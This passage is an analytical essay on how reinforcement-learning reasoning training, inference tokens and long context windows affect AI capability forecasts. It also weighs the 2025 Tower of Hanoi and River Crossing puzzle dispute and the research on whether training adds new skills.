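advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two attempts out of eight are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works only on problems that the model solves some of the time.

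Even small experiments involve many attempts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers per problem for 512 problems at each of 200 training steps, or about 1.6 million answers in total.

The reward depends only on the final answer, so nobody has to show the model how to think. If checking its work tends to produce right answers, the training reinforces checking. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters this way. On competition math, its answers grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,500, and it wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, up from 0.3.

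### A gain of about ten

In August 2025, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training, using an S-shaped curve fitted to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, o1 at its high setting performed as well as GPT-4o would have with about 9 times the pretraining compute. OpenAI probably used less than 20% more training compute to achieve this gain.

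They repeated this for two sets of competition math problems and for other pairs of models. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value around 10.

The comparison of Anthropic's models required assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Users can turn the newer model's extended thinking on or off. With it off, any gain over the older model should come from training, and turning it on adds the gain from longer thinking. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain is a factor of about 3 from each.

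Davidson and colleagues list several larger multiples, including 3,900 for InstructGPT, but those come from tests that suited the technique. The gain from reasoning models is remarkable mainly because it extends across so many benchmarks. Ho and Berg compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts across Epoch AI's benchmarks and found essentially no improvement on only about a tenth of them. Scores on most of the rest rose by more than 5 percentage points. The exceptions included guessing where someone took a photograph and writing fiction. It is hard to check automatically whether a story is good, so developers may have had trouble training models to write fiction. That can't be the full explanation, because o1 also beat the larger GPT-4.5 on a test of open-ended answers.

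Ho and Berg describe parts of their own method as "quite suspicious". They had few data points, test questions may have leaked into training data, and they could not confirm which models shared a base. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o, for example. Some errors would make the true gain larger than their estimate. Newer GPT models benefited from better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so the curve overstates how much compute alone achieves and therefore understates how much more GPT-4o would have needed. However, benchmarks mostly have answers that are easy to check, and reasoning models do best on such questions, so applying the factor of 10 to office work in general would be a guess.

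The gain also depends on how long the models think. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and turning it on multiplied that by another 10 to 20. At the trade-off between training and inference compute that Jones found in Hex, the combined increase of 20 to 60 times would be equivalent to 12 to 30 times the training compute. The extra tokens would then account for the whole gain without any contribution from the training.

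### Paying again for every answer

In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord reached a similar conclusion from Epoch AI's data. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it used, and they fell close to a straight line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only slightly below that line. That gap is the improvement from training when both models use the same number of tokens. The rest of the gain comes from using more tokens.

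| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Further gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME (competition math) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord's shares are higher than Ho and Berg's even split partly because he doesn't credit training with the extra tokens the new model writes when its extended thinking is off. He also measures the gains in points rather than compute. His analysis has the same weakness as theirs, since it assumes that Anthropic built one model from the other. The straight line also has to bend before it reaches 100%.

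His main point is that reasoning training added perhaps 1% to the cost of training early reasoning models, but using them at full strength on the hardest MATH problems took about 30 times as many tokens. The extra tokens cost money on every question, and the leading companies were already spending more on running their models than on training them.

Only part of the gain should therefore count as the removal of a handicap. GPT-4o was free to write a very long answer but could not make good use of the space, and training largely removed that handicap. The tokens are an input, like an employee's hours. Even when a model can use them well, a better answer requires buying more of them, and the next question requires buying them again. A forecaster should treat the training as unhobbling and the tokens as inference compute, with a price and a budget. Aschenbrenner's term "test-time compute overhang"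 blurs this distinction because it suggests a reserve that developers can release once.

The extra cost may not stay high, though. *From GPT-4 to AGI* estimates that the cost of getting half the MATH problems right fell by a factor of nearly 1,000 in under two years. At that pace, an answer with 30 times the tokens would, after about a year, cost what a short answer did at the start. But short answers would get cheaper too, so customers would still have to choose between a cheaper answer and a better one.

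### What the model could already do

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning training uncovers a latent ability or supplies a missing skill.

Nathan Lambert argues for the first view in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He compares developers to Formula 1 teams, which start the season with a new chassis and engine and then make the car much faster by improving the rest of it. His best evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand math problems produced better results than fine-tuning on millions of worked solutions, which would be strange if the model were learning mathematics from scratch.

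*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea by giving models many attempts at each problem. Its measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will almost always fail on its first attempt but has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. If training only makes such rare successes more common, the base model should catch up with the trained model given enough attempts.

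The trained models solved more problems than their base models on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them in math, programming and visual reasoning when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one math benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. Training appears to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, while making some rare solutions even rarer.

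A model can also reach a correct answer by luck in 256 attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of 25, at least one of its solutions was valid. Luck is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test. The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions. By contrast, distillation (fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's solutions) raised the model's scores at every number of attempts.

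This is good evidence of latent ability, but the definition of "latent" is generous. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce the right solution given an astronomical number of attempts, and they stop at about 1,000 because that is practical. A model that succeeds once in 256 attempts is useful to somebody with a program that checks answers, but somebody who wants a marketing plan has no such program and would have to read 256 plans. For that person, a model that succeeds reliably has, in practice, a new ability, whatever its base model could do.

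### Teaching a model something new

Nobody outside the laboratories knows exactly what a commercial model saw in pretraining, so researchers have used artificial tasks to test whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used invented operations on strings of text. The model first learned individual operations. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one operation to the result of another, in combinations it had never seen, and the skill carried over to longer chains and a different task. Ordinary training on the same data didn't have this effect.

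Other studies had less success. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped a model chain three to five algebra problems together, but only if earlier training had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, reinforcement learning made no difference, even though the model could solve each part. *OMEGA* (2025) found that accuracy stayed near zero in most settings when math problems required a new kind of strategy.

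*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers the best explanation for the conflict. Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained a small model on invented math problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. On problems within the original range, the trained model did better on its first attempt but no better when given 128 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues had found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised the 128-attempt score on longer problems by up to 42%. Training on much harder problems didn't reliably help.

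The training formula predicts roughly this pattern. The model has little to learn from easy problems, and if every attempt at a hard problem fails, the advantages are all zero, so the model can gain new skill only from problems between these extremes.

Developers can widen that band by other means. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned their models before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, using a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the models could solve in 256 attempts. This raised the average share of test problems solved in 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) recommends a similar approach on a larger scale, in which developers would teach the missing basic skills in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning,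 and then use reinforcement learning to combine and strengthen them.

The newest experiments on ordinary models mostly support the view that training uncovers abilities the base model already has, with exceptions where the base model was weak. Cheng and colleagues found in October 2026 that math training usually improved first attempts and lowered the share of math problems solved in 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a planning task that their Qwen model rarely solved, training raised the first-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the 1,024-attempt score from 34% to 51%. They also found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers followed a strategy absent from the base model's answers to the same question. They sampled only 16 base answers per question, so these may be strategies the base model uses rarely rather than new skills.

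*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school math problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model could solve all 29 when given 64 attempts. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked a one-billion-parameter model as it trained on similar problems. Its first-attempt score rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its 256-attempt score rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge before training. This is true for nearly all the problems, but the rise in the 256-attempt score doesn't fit the idea that training only uncovers existing knowledge. Grade-school math is also a poor test of whether training adds new skills, because the base model can already do almost all of it.

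The effect of training also depends on the model. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that training only sharpened what Qwen already did but nearly tripled the accuracy of Llama and Gemma, and interprets the larger gain as a sign of new behavior. A gain of that size doesn't establish new behavior, because a model that goes from one success in ten to three in ten may only be producing solutions it could already reach more often.

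Zhang, Lu and colleagues came closest to locating the change. Their base model solved 10.0% of the AIME competition problems on the first attempt, and the trained version solved 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two disagreed, which was about 4% of the time. This raised the base model's score to 18.4%, about 90% of the full gain. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain alone.

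So the base model could write almost all of a good solution and mainly needed help with a few key choices. But it would not have made those choices unaided, and making it favor its own most likely solutions more strongly did not consistently improve its results on AIME. Whether knowing when to stop and check is a skill or just a habit may depend partly on how those terms are defined.

For the forecast, what the gains are called matters less than whether training can keep producing them. If training only uncovers abilities the base model already has, each base model limits the gain. If training also adds some skill at the edge of what the model can do, problems that were too hard in one round become useful in the next. Cai and colleagues' three rounds suggest that this can happen with a little outside help. However, most of these experiments used short training runs on models with 1 to 32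 billion parameters, and the leading developers have gone far beyond that.

### The training stops being cheap

Before reasoning models, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). To illustrate the appeal of reasoning training, it gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Spending the same $2 million on reasoning training could bring a model with $20 million of pretraining to about the same level, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

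Reasoning training gave large gains at low cost, so labs quickly scaled it up. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that DeepSeek spent roughly $1 million on the reasoning training of R1, which performed about as well as o1. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1 and announced it within months. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning compute was growing tenfold every three to five months. In the notes to its data, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning used about 10% as much compute as pretraining for o3, and between 10% and 100% for xAI's Grok 4, though a slide at Grok 4's launch implied 100%.

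Tenfold increases are almost free at first and then suddenly very expensive. If pretraining costs 1 unit:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 450% |

In the first row of the table, reasoning training uses little enough compute to count as a post-training enhancement, but by the third row it accounts for half of the total. The "small amount" of reinforcement learning that Aschenbrenner described was enough to produce the first reasoning models, but developers used much more to keep improving them.

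The returns to that spending are uncertain. Ord compared the slopes of two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, both without numbers on the compute axis. He concluded that raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times as much compute for thinking or 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, found that results follow an S-curve and level off. Some leveling is inevitable because scores can't exceed 100%. But larger models leveled off at higher scores, so pretraining still limits how much reinforcement learning can achieve.

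Epoch AI thinks OpenAI responded to these incentives by focusing on post-training a smaller model, and that GPT-5 therefore took less training compute than GPT-4.5. In September 2025, Epoch expected the rapid growth in post-training to last not much more than another year, after which developers would have to expand their whole training budget. The sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026 suggests that pretraining has again become a major source of progress, though loss figures can't show how much came from compute and how much from better methods.

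### A bend in the trend

The arrival of reasoning models roughly coincided with faster progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit bends on April 8, 2024, when the pace rises from about 8 points a year to 15. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up by about 40%, with the bend in October 2024.

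The acceleration is fairly well established, but its size and date are not. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. The fit uses only 17 record-setting models, and Epoch AI didn't compare it with a smooth exponential curve, which would have no bend.

The date also fits poorly with the idea that reasoning models caused the change. The 90% interval for the bend ends on August 19, 2024, more than three weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview. A sudden jump in late 2024 might have pulled the estimated bend earlier, because two connected lines can't represent a jump. Ordinary models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet were also improving quickly that summer.

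Comparing models released at about the same time gives better evidence. In April 2025, OpenAI released the non-reasoning model GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3 within two days of each other. They scored 137.4 and 146.8 on the index. The 9.4-point gap is more than a year of progress at the old rate, although some of it may come from differences other than reasoning training.

A gap like that can explain a jump in the index but not, by itself, a steeper slope. If developers had removed one handicap and changed nothing else, scores would have risen once and then continued at their former pace. But the faster pace fits the data through the end of 2025, while developers were rapidly increasing both reinforcement learning and thinking time. Those increases probably explain more of the continued faster pace than the original unhobbling does.

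## The 2025 puzzle tests and whether models lacked tools or ability

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models failed completely on larger versions of well-known puzzles. Critics replied that the tests had handicapped the models by demanding very long answers and not letting them write code. Kannegieter and Aschenbrenner had a similar disagreement about GPT-4, but the puzzle dispute is easier to judge because a computer can check every move.

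### Four puzzles and where the models failed

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose puzzles whose size, n, they could raise without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | From 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
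| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line by sliding and jumping forward | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | By 4 of each color (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs | Mostly from 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks, moving only the top ones | Grows roughly in line with n | By 30 blocks |

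"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without reasoning, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. None of the models had tools, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, even when ordinary models could spend the same number of tokens on repeated attempts. This counts somewhat against the view that reasoning training only makes models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach. On the largest puzzles, both kinds scored about zero. As the puzzles approached that size, reasoning models also began to use fewer tokens on reasoning, although they had plenty left.

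The number of moves didn't predict which puzzles were hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved five-disk Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. In one attempt with only two pairs, it wrongly rejected legal moves three times, then missed a real violation and declared its plan correct. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has few worked examples of larger river crossings. They concluded that current methods may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

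Their most striking result was that giving the models an algorithm didn't help on either Hanoi or Checker Jumping. This is good evidence for Hanoi, where the algorithm dictates every move. But the Checker Jumping algorithm is a search that tries each legal move and backs out of dead ends, so a model following it perfectly would still have to find the solution. *LEAD* (2026) uses a better design. It gives the model the optimal strategy for both puzzles and has it write out the position after each move, so researchers can distinguish a badly chosen move from a badly executed one.

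### Long answers and impossible crossings

The best-known reply is by Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argues that the models ran out of room. At about 10 tokens a move, the final list for Hanoi needs:

10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens

A full solution therefore takes 2,550 tokens for 8 disks, about 41,000 for 12 and about 82,000 for 13. A 13-disk solution doesn't fit into 64,000 tokens, but an 8-disk solution needs only 4% of them. An earlier draft put the limit at about 7 disks because it assumed that models rewrite the whole list at every step, but readers pointed out that they don't. Lawsen now accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models choose to cut their answers short. In someone else's replication, one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

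This probably explains some failures, but stopping early is a different failure from making a wrong move. With 10 disks, which take 1,023 moves, the first wrong move typically came at around move 100. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Hanoi test with a budget of 30,000 tokens, and no answer was cut off. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the towers above 12 disks, whose solutions couldn't fit.

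Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is much stronger. With a boat for three, no solution exists for six or more pairs, and the Apple team had marked models wrong for not finding one. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule that a boat for k people can carry n pairs across only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. For k = 3, the limit is five pairs. The revised Apple paper leaves out the larger cases, with only the indirect explanation that the puzzle's "dynamics shift considerably" there. But the models also failed on solvable puzzles, mostly failing from three pairs up.

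### A sudden collapse without a sudden loss of ability

The word "collapse" suggests that a model reasons well up to some size and then stops reasoning. But Hanoi roughly doubles in length with every disk, so even a constant error rate would produce a steep drop. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect answer is 0.99 raised to the number of moves:

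| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, develop this idea for long, repetitive tasks. Treating errors as independent fit their data badly, so they assume that small inaccuracies in a model's attention (the mechanism that picks out the relevant earlier tokens) build up until the model produces a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, one for the noise rate and one for how many wrong tokens are plausible. Across about 200,000 prompts, it matched the accuracy of three reasoning models on most of eight tasks, but it failed completely in one case.

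Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out chance errors by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token. It still collapsed, slightly earlier on Hanoi, at 8 disks instead of 9. This shows that random sampling wasn't the cause, but inaccurate attention still could be, because it remains when sampling is switched off. If so, the model knows how to solve the puzzle but can't carry out hundreds of steps without a slip. That is still a limitation, but a more reliable way to carry out the steps might remove it.

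### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish a system's competence (what it knows) from its performance (what it does when tested). The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for language, where a native speaker who knows the right form may still slip and say "I swimmed." In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that researchers should apply the distinction to machines as they already do to infants and animals.

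Infants stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, so they know something about gravity even though their poor motor control makes them drop their toys as if they didn't. Chimpanzees might have failed to learn English only because their vocal tracts can't produce it, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language instead. He learned some signs but never the grammar, which suggests that his vocal tract wasn't the only obstacle. In both cases, researchers removed a suspected handicap and checked whether the ability was there, which is also how one would test a claim of unhobbling.

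Firestone suggests three ways to make a comparison fair: giving machines human limits, giving humans machine limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. For example, image-recognition software labels some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, which seems less absurd given that it has to choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the software more often than chance. Other differences remain in a fair test. On one problem about whether two shapes are the same, people needed six examples, while the best network of the type tested still performed near chance after a million.

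For Hanoi, the second method would mean asking people to dictate 255 moves without pegs in front of them. Shojaee and colleagues report no human scores on their puzzles, so readers have to imagine how people would do. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against scoring a machine against an inflated idea of what people can do, which he calls "anthropofabulation".

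### The same puzzles with a scratchpad or Python

Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks and reports "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. He gives no percentage and admits he ran too few trials. He also says he used the same models as Apple, but of the four he lists, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears in Apple's paper.

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, ran a fuller test a month later. They used DeepSeek-V3, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and two versions of Qwen 3, with five attempts per puzzle. The scratchpad let a model write its answer in up to five parts and pass itself notes on the current position. With Python, the model wrote a program and the researchers ran it. These are the DeepSeek models' successes out of five at size 9:

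| Model and aid | Hanoi | Blocks World | Checker Jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, no aid | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R1, no aid | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V3, scratchpad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R1, scratchpad | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| V3, Python | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| R1, Python | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The scratchpad gave the models more room but didn't help with Hanoi at all, which is further evidence that a lack of room wasn't the problem. With Python, all four models solved Hanoi with up to 13 disks. In Blocks World, neither Python nor reasoning training helped much alone at this size, but models with both solved every case. A forecaster who measured the two separately and added the results would expect about one success in five.

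Some of the other figures look wrong. R1 with Python gets four out of five on River Crossing at every size up to 13 pairs, yet Song and colleagues say they kept Apple's boat sizes, which make puzzles with 7 or more pairs impossible. Either they used a larger boat or their solution checker accepted illegal crossings. The zeros for Checker Jumping are also strange, because with three checkers of each color the board has only 140 possible arrangements, and a simple search program should solve it at once. All four models may have written bad programs, or the researchers may have run or graded them wrongly. The abstract's claim that reasoning models with tools consistently beat ordinary ones doesn't hold for Hanoi with Python, where all four models got full marks.

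### Which aids to allow

In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) attribute the collapse to the missing tools and call it an "agentic gap". Shojaee and colleagues respond by comparing the test to a math exam. A student who has to integrate by hand can't object that software would give the answer at once, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands.

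They are right that success with a tool doesn't prove a model's reasoning is "intact", as Lawsen puts it. Hanoi is a common beginner's programming exercise, so his models may have memorized the program they wrote. Their success shows only that a model with an interpreter can solve the puzzle. Tools may even make a model reason less. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that tools raised scores by up to 19.3 percentage points, but the models' written reasoning became shallower, and less coherent the more often they called the tool.

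But the exam comparison suits some questions better than others. If the question is whether a model can carry out a long procedure exactly, a program would do the work being tested, and so would a set of pegs that keeps track of the disks. Pencil and paper seem fair, and a reasoning model more or less has them, since it can write down each position. If the question is whether the model understands the rules, it should also get the pegs, because people normally do. If the question is whether an AI system can do a job, it should get whatever an employee would have, including a computer.

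Shojaee and colleagues also ask how anyone could expect a model to write complex code if it can't reliably follow a sequence of steps. The worry was reasonable, but a model's ability to recite moves turned out to be a poor guide to its ability to program. All four of Song's models failed at nine disks but wrote programs that solved thirteen, and the best system in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* has since fixed nearly all of that benchmark's bugs.

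Whether a limit is artificial depends on the job as well as the model. For a forecast of office work, barring Python from a Hanoi test is artificial, and the low scores mean little. The River Crossing failures are harder to dismiss. With two or three pairs, the puzzle is solvable and the answer is short, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet misapplied a rule in its prompt. That looks like a missing skill, at least in that model, although it might have compensated by writing a program.

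### Newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles, again asking for the full solution. All six solved the two easiest levels of Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. Only Gemini 3 Pro solved the fourth level of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs, and no model solved the fifth. GPT-5 Pro failed the fourth level of both puzzles but did by far the best on logic problems, which it solved up to level 6. These levels differ from Apple's disk counts, so the results can't show how much models have improved since 2025. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so the results don't show the limits of models available in December 2026.

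In Utsho and colleagues' own formula for Hanoi, as in the 99% example above, a constant error rate produces a sudden drop in performance. They take such a drop as a sign of pattern matching because they expected real reasoning to decline gradually with difficulty.

*The Deterministic Horizon* reports that leading models lose accuracy on problems that require an exact chain of more than roughly 19 to 31 steps. R1 solved 127-move Hanoi in all five attempts in Song and colleagues' tests, so the threshold must depend on the task, and perhaps on how familiar it is. The other examples in *The Deterministic Horizon* are closer to office work, such as following a precise plan or keeping a set of records consistent, and the paper recommends using tools for such jobs. An AI remote worker would have to recognize without being told that a job needs a program. Neither Lawsen nor Song and colleagues tested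 whether models can do this, because they told the models to write one.

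## Long context and the missing memory

The first of Aschenbrenner's three steps to a remote worker was to "onboard" the model, perhaps with only a very long context window. *From GPT-4 to AGI* lists the lack of long-term memory as a separate handicap, but a big enough window would help with that too, because earlier material would stay in the model's input. Context windows have since grown enormously, but agents still learn much less from their own work than an employee does.

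### What limits a context window

A model stores what it learned in training in its weights, or parameters. Anything newer has to be in the context window. Most models process the window with attention, which compares each token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the computation for attention. A window of a million tokens is about 500 times as long as GPT-3's and needs about 250,000 times as many comparisons. The chips also have to store intermediate results for every token while the model runs. Developers have found many ways to reduce the computation and memory needed, but long inputs remain slow and expensive.

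Models also need training on long text to handle it well, but too long a training window can hurt performance. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared models trained with windows of different lengths and found that longer windows helped only up to a point. Performance tended to level off or fall once the training window was roughly 10 to 100 times the average length of the test material.

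GPT-4, which came between GPT-3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had a context window of up to 32,000 tokens in 2023. In February 2024, Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *Our next-generation model* that Gemini's one-million-token window could hold over 700,000 words or 30,000 lines of code. Google had tested 10 million tokens in research.

Context windows have grown much more slowly since. Some developers advertise windows of several million tokens, but *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models this October only up to 512,000, because a million would not have left enough room for reasoning. By Aschenbrenner's estimate of how fast people think, a million tokens is about four working weeks of thought, not counting anything the employee reads. That may be enough to start a job, but the window would be full before the second month.

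### A language from a grammar book

Aschenbrenner's best example of context making a model more capable is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which learned Kalamang from reference materials in its context window. Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly appears online. Pichai and Hassabis reported that the model, given a grammar manual, translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material.

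In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which part of the book was responsible. They also point out that the person in Google's comparison was not fluent and had graded the translations, including that person's own. They gave the book's translated examples and its grammatical explanations separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model. The scores measure overlap with a correct translation, out of 100.

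| Text in the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |

The book roughly tripled the scores without any change to the model, so the context did add an ability. But less than a fifth of the book produced most of the gain. The explanations alone also doubled the scores, and Aycock and colleagues found a simpler reason for this than the model having studied the grammar. Scores rose with the share of the test sentences' words that appeared anywhere in the prompt, and the explanations contain many Kalamang words.

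The researchers also fine-tuned a small translation model on the book's example sentences, which took an hour on one chip. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but only 28.6 when translating into English. A long context window can therefore replace some training, but the model has to process the book again in each new session.

If the same pattern holds at work, a company would onboard a model better with finished assignments than with its employee handbook. The experiment used a small model from 2024, though, and a reasoning model might learn more from the explanations.

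### Finding a fact is the easy part

Google's main evidence that Gemini could use its whole context window was a test of finding one sentence hidden in a long text. Gemini found the sentence 99% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens. Later tests require more than finding one sentence, and models do much worse on them.

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. In its retrieval test, the model has to pick out the right one of eight similar items hidden in the input. GPT-5.2 averaged 88 on this test for inputs up to 128,000 tokens and 47 when the average included inputs up to a million. Claude Opus 4.6's overall score fell the least between the two ranges, by 8.5%, compared with 24% for the average model. Some of these losses reflect small context windows rather than poor reading, because *ATLAS* cut the middle out of any input that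 a model couldn't fit.

Accuracy can fall well before the window is full. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), all 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens did worse on the longer input, by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Many also became more likely to invent answers about things the documents never mention. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that three current models used evidence least when it was near the middle of the input, even in texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

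Yen and colleagues separate three ways of using a long input. Recall means finding a fact in the input. State tracking means working out where things stand after many changes, such as which cup hides a ball after hundreds of swaps. Pattern learning means inferring a rule or a preference from many examples, such as how a particular chess player tends to move. The leading models were nearly perfect at recall with 512,000 tokens. On cup swapping and two other tracking tasks, they often did no better than a naive guess. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, some models' scores on state tracking and pattern learning fell by as much as 80%.

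The tracking results are less worrying than they look, because the models were told not to solve those tasks with code. A short program can follow any number of cups, and an agent in an office would have a computer to run it on. The Tower of Hanoi dispute raised the same issue.

Pattern learning matters more for onboarding, because new employees pick up much of what they know by watching what their colleagues accept and reject. It ought to get easier with more examples. Some models did improve at first, but then they got worse as the examples piled up. One open model looked at two examples from a market-forecasting task, decided that the answer was always the last number in the data, and ignored the rest. (Markets are hard for anyone to predict, so the low scores on those tasks say little. The chess and ranking tasks are fairer.)

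Huang and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since GPT-5.2 scored 98 on learning from examples across the full range. But according to Yen and colleagues, earlier tests of this kind were limited to sorting items into categories and learning the answer format. Those tasks are much easier than learning a manager's taste.

### Notes, searches and summaries

Developers have mostly stopped trying to fit everything into the window. Their agents keep information outside it and load a little at a time.

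The simplest method is retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents and pastes the best matches into the prompt. The estimates of its compute-equivalent gain showed that it helps most when the store holds a close match. Agents can also write notes to read in later sessions. Within one long session, summaries of the earlier conversation serve the same purpose.

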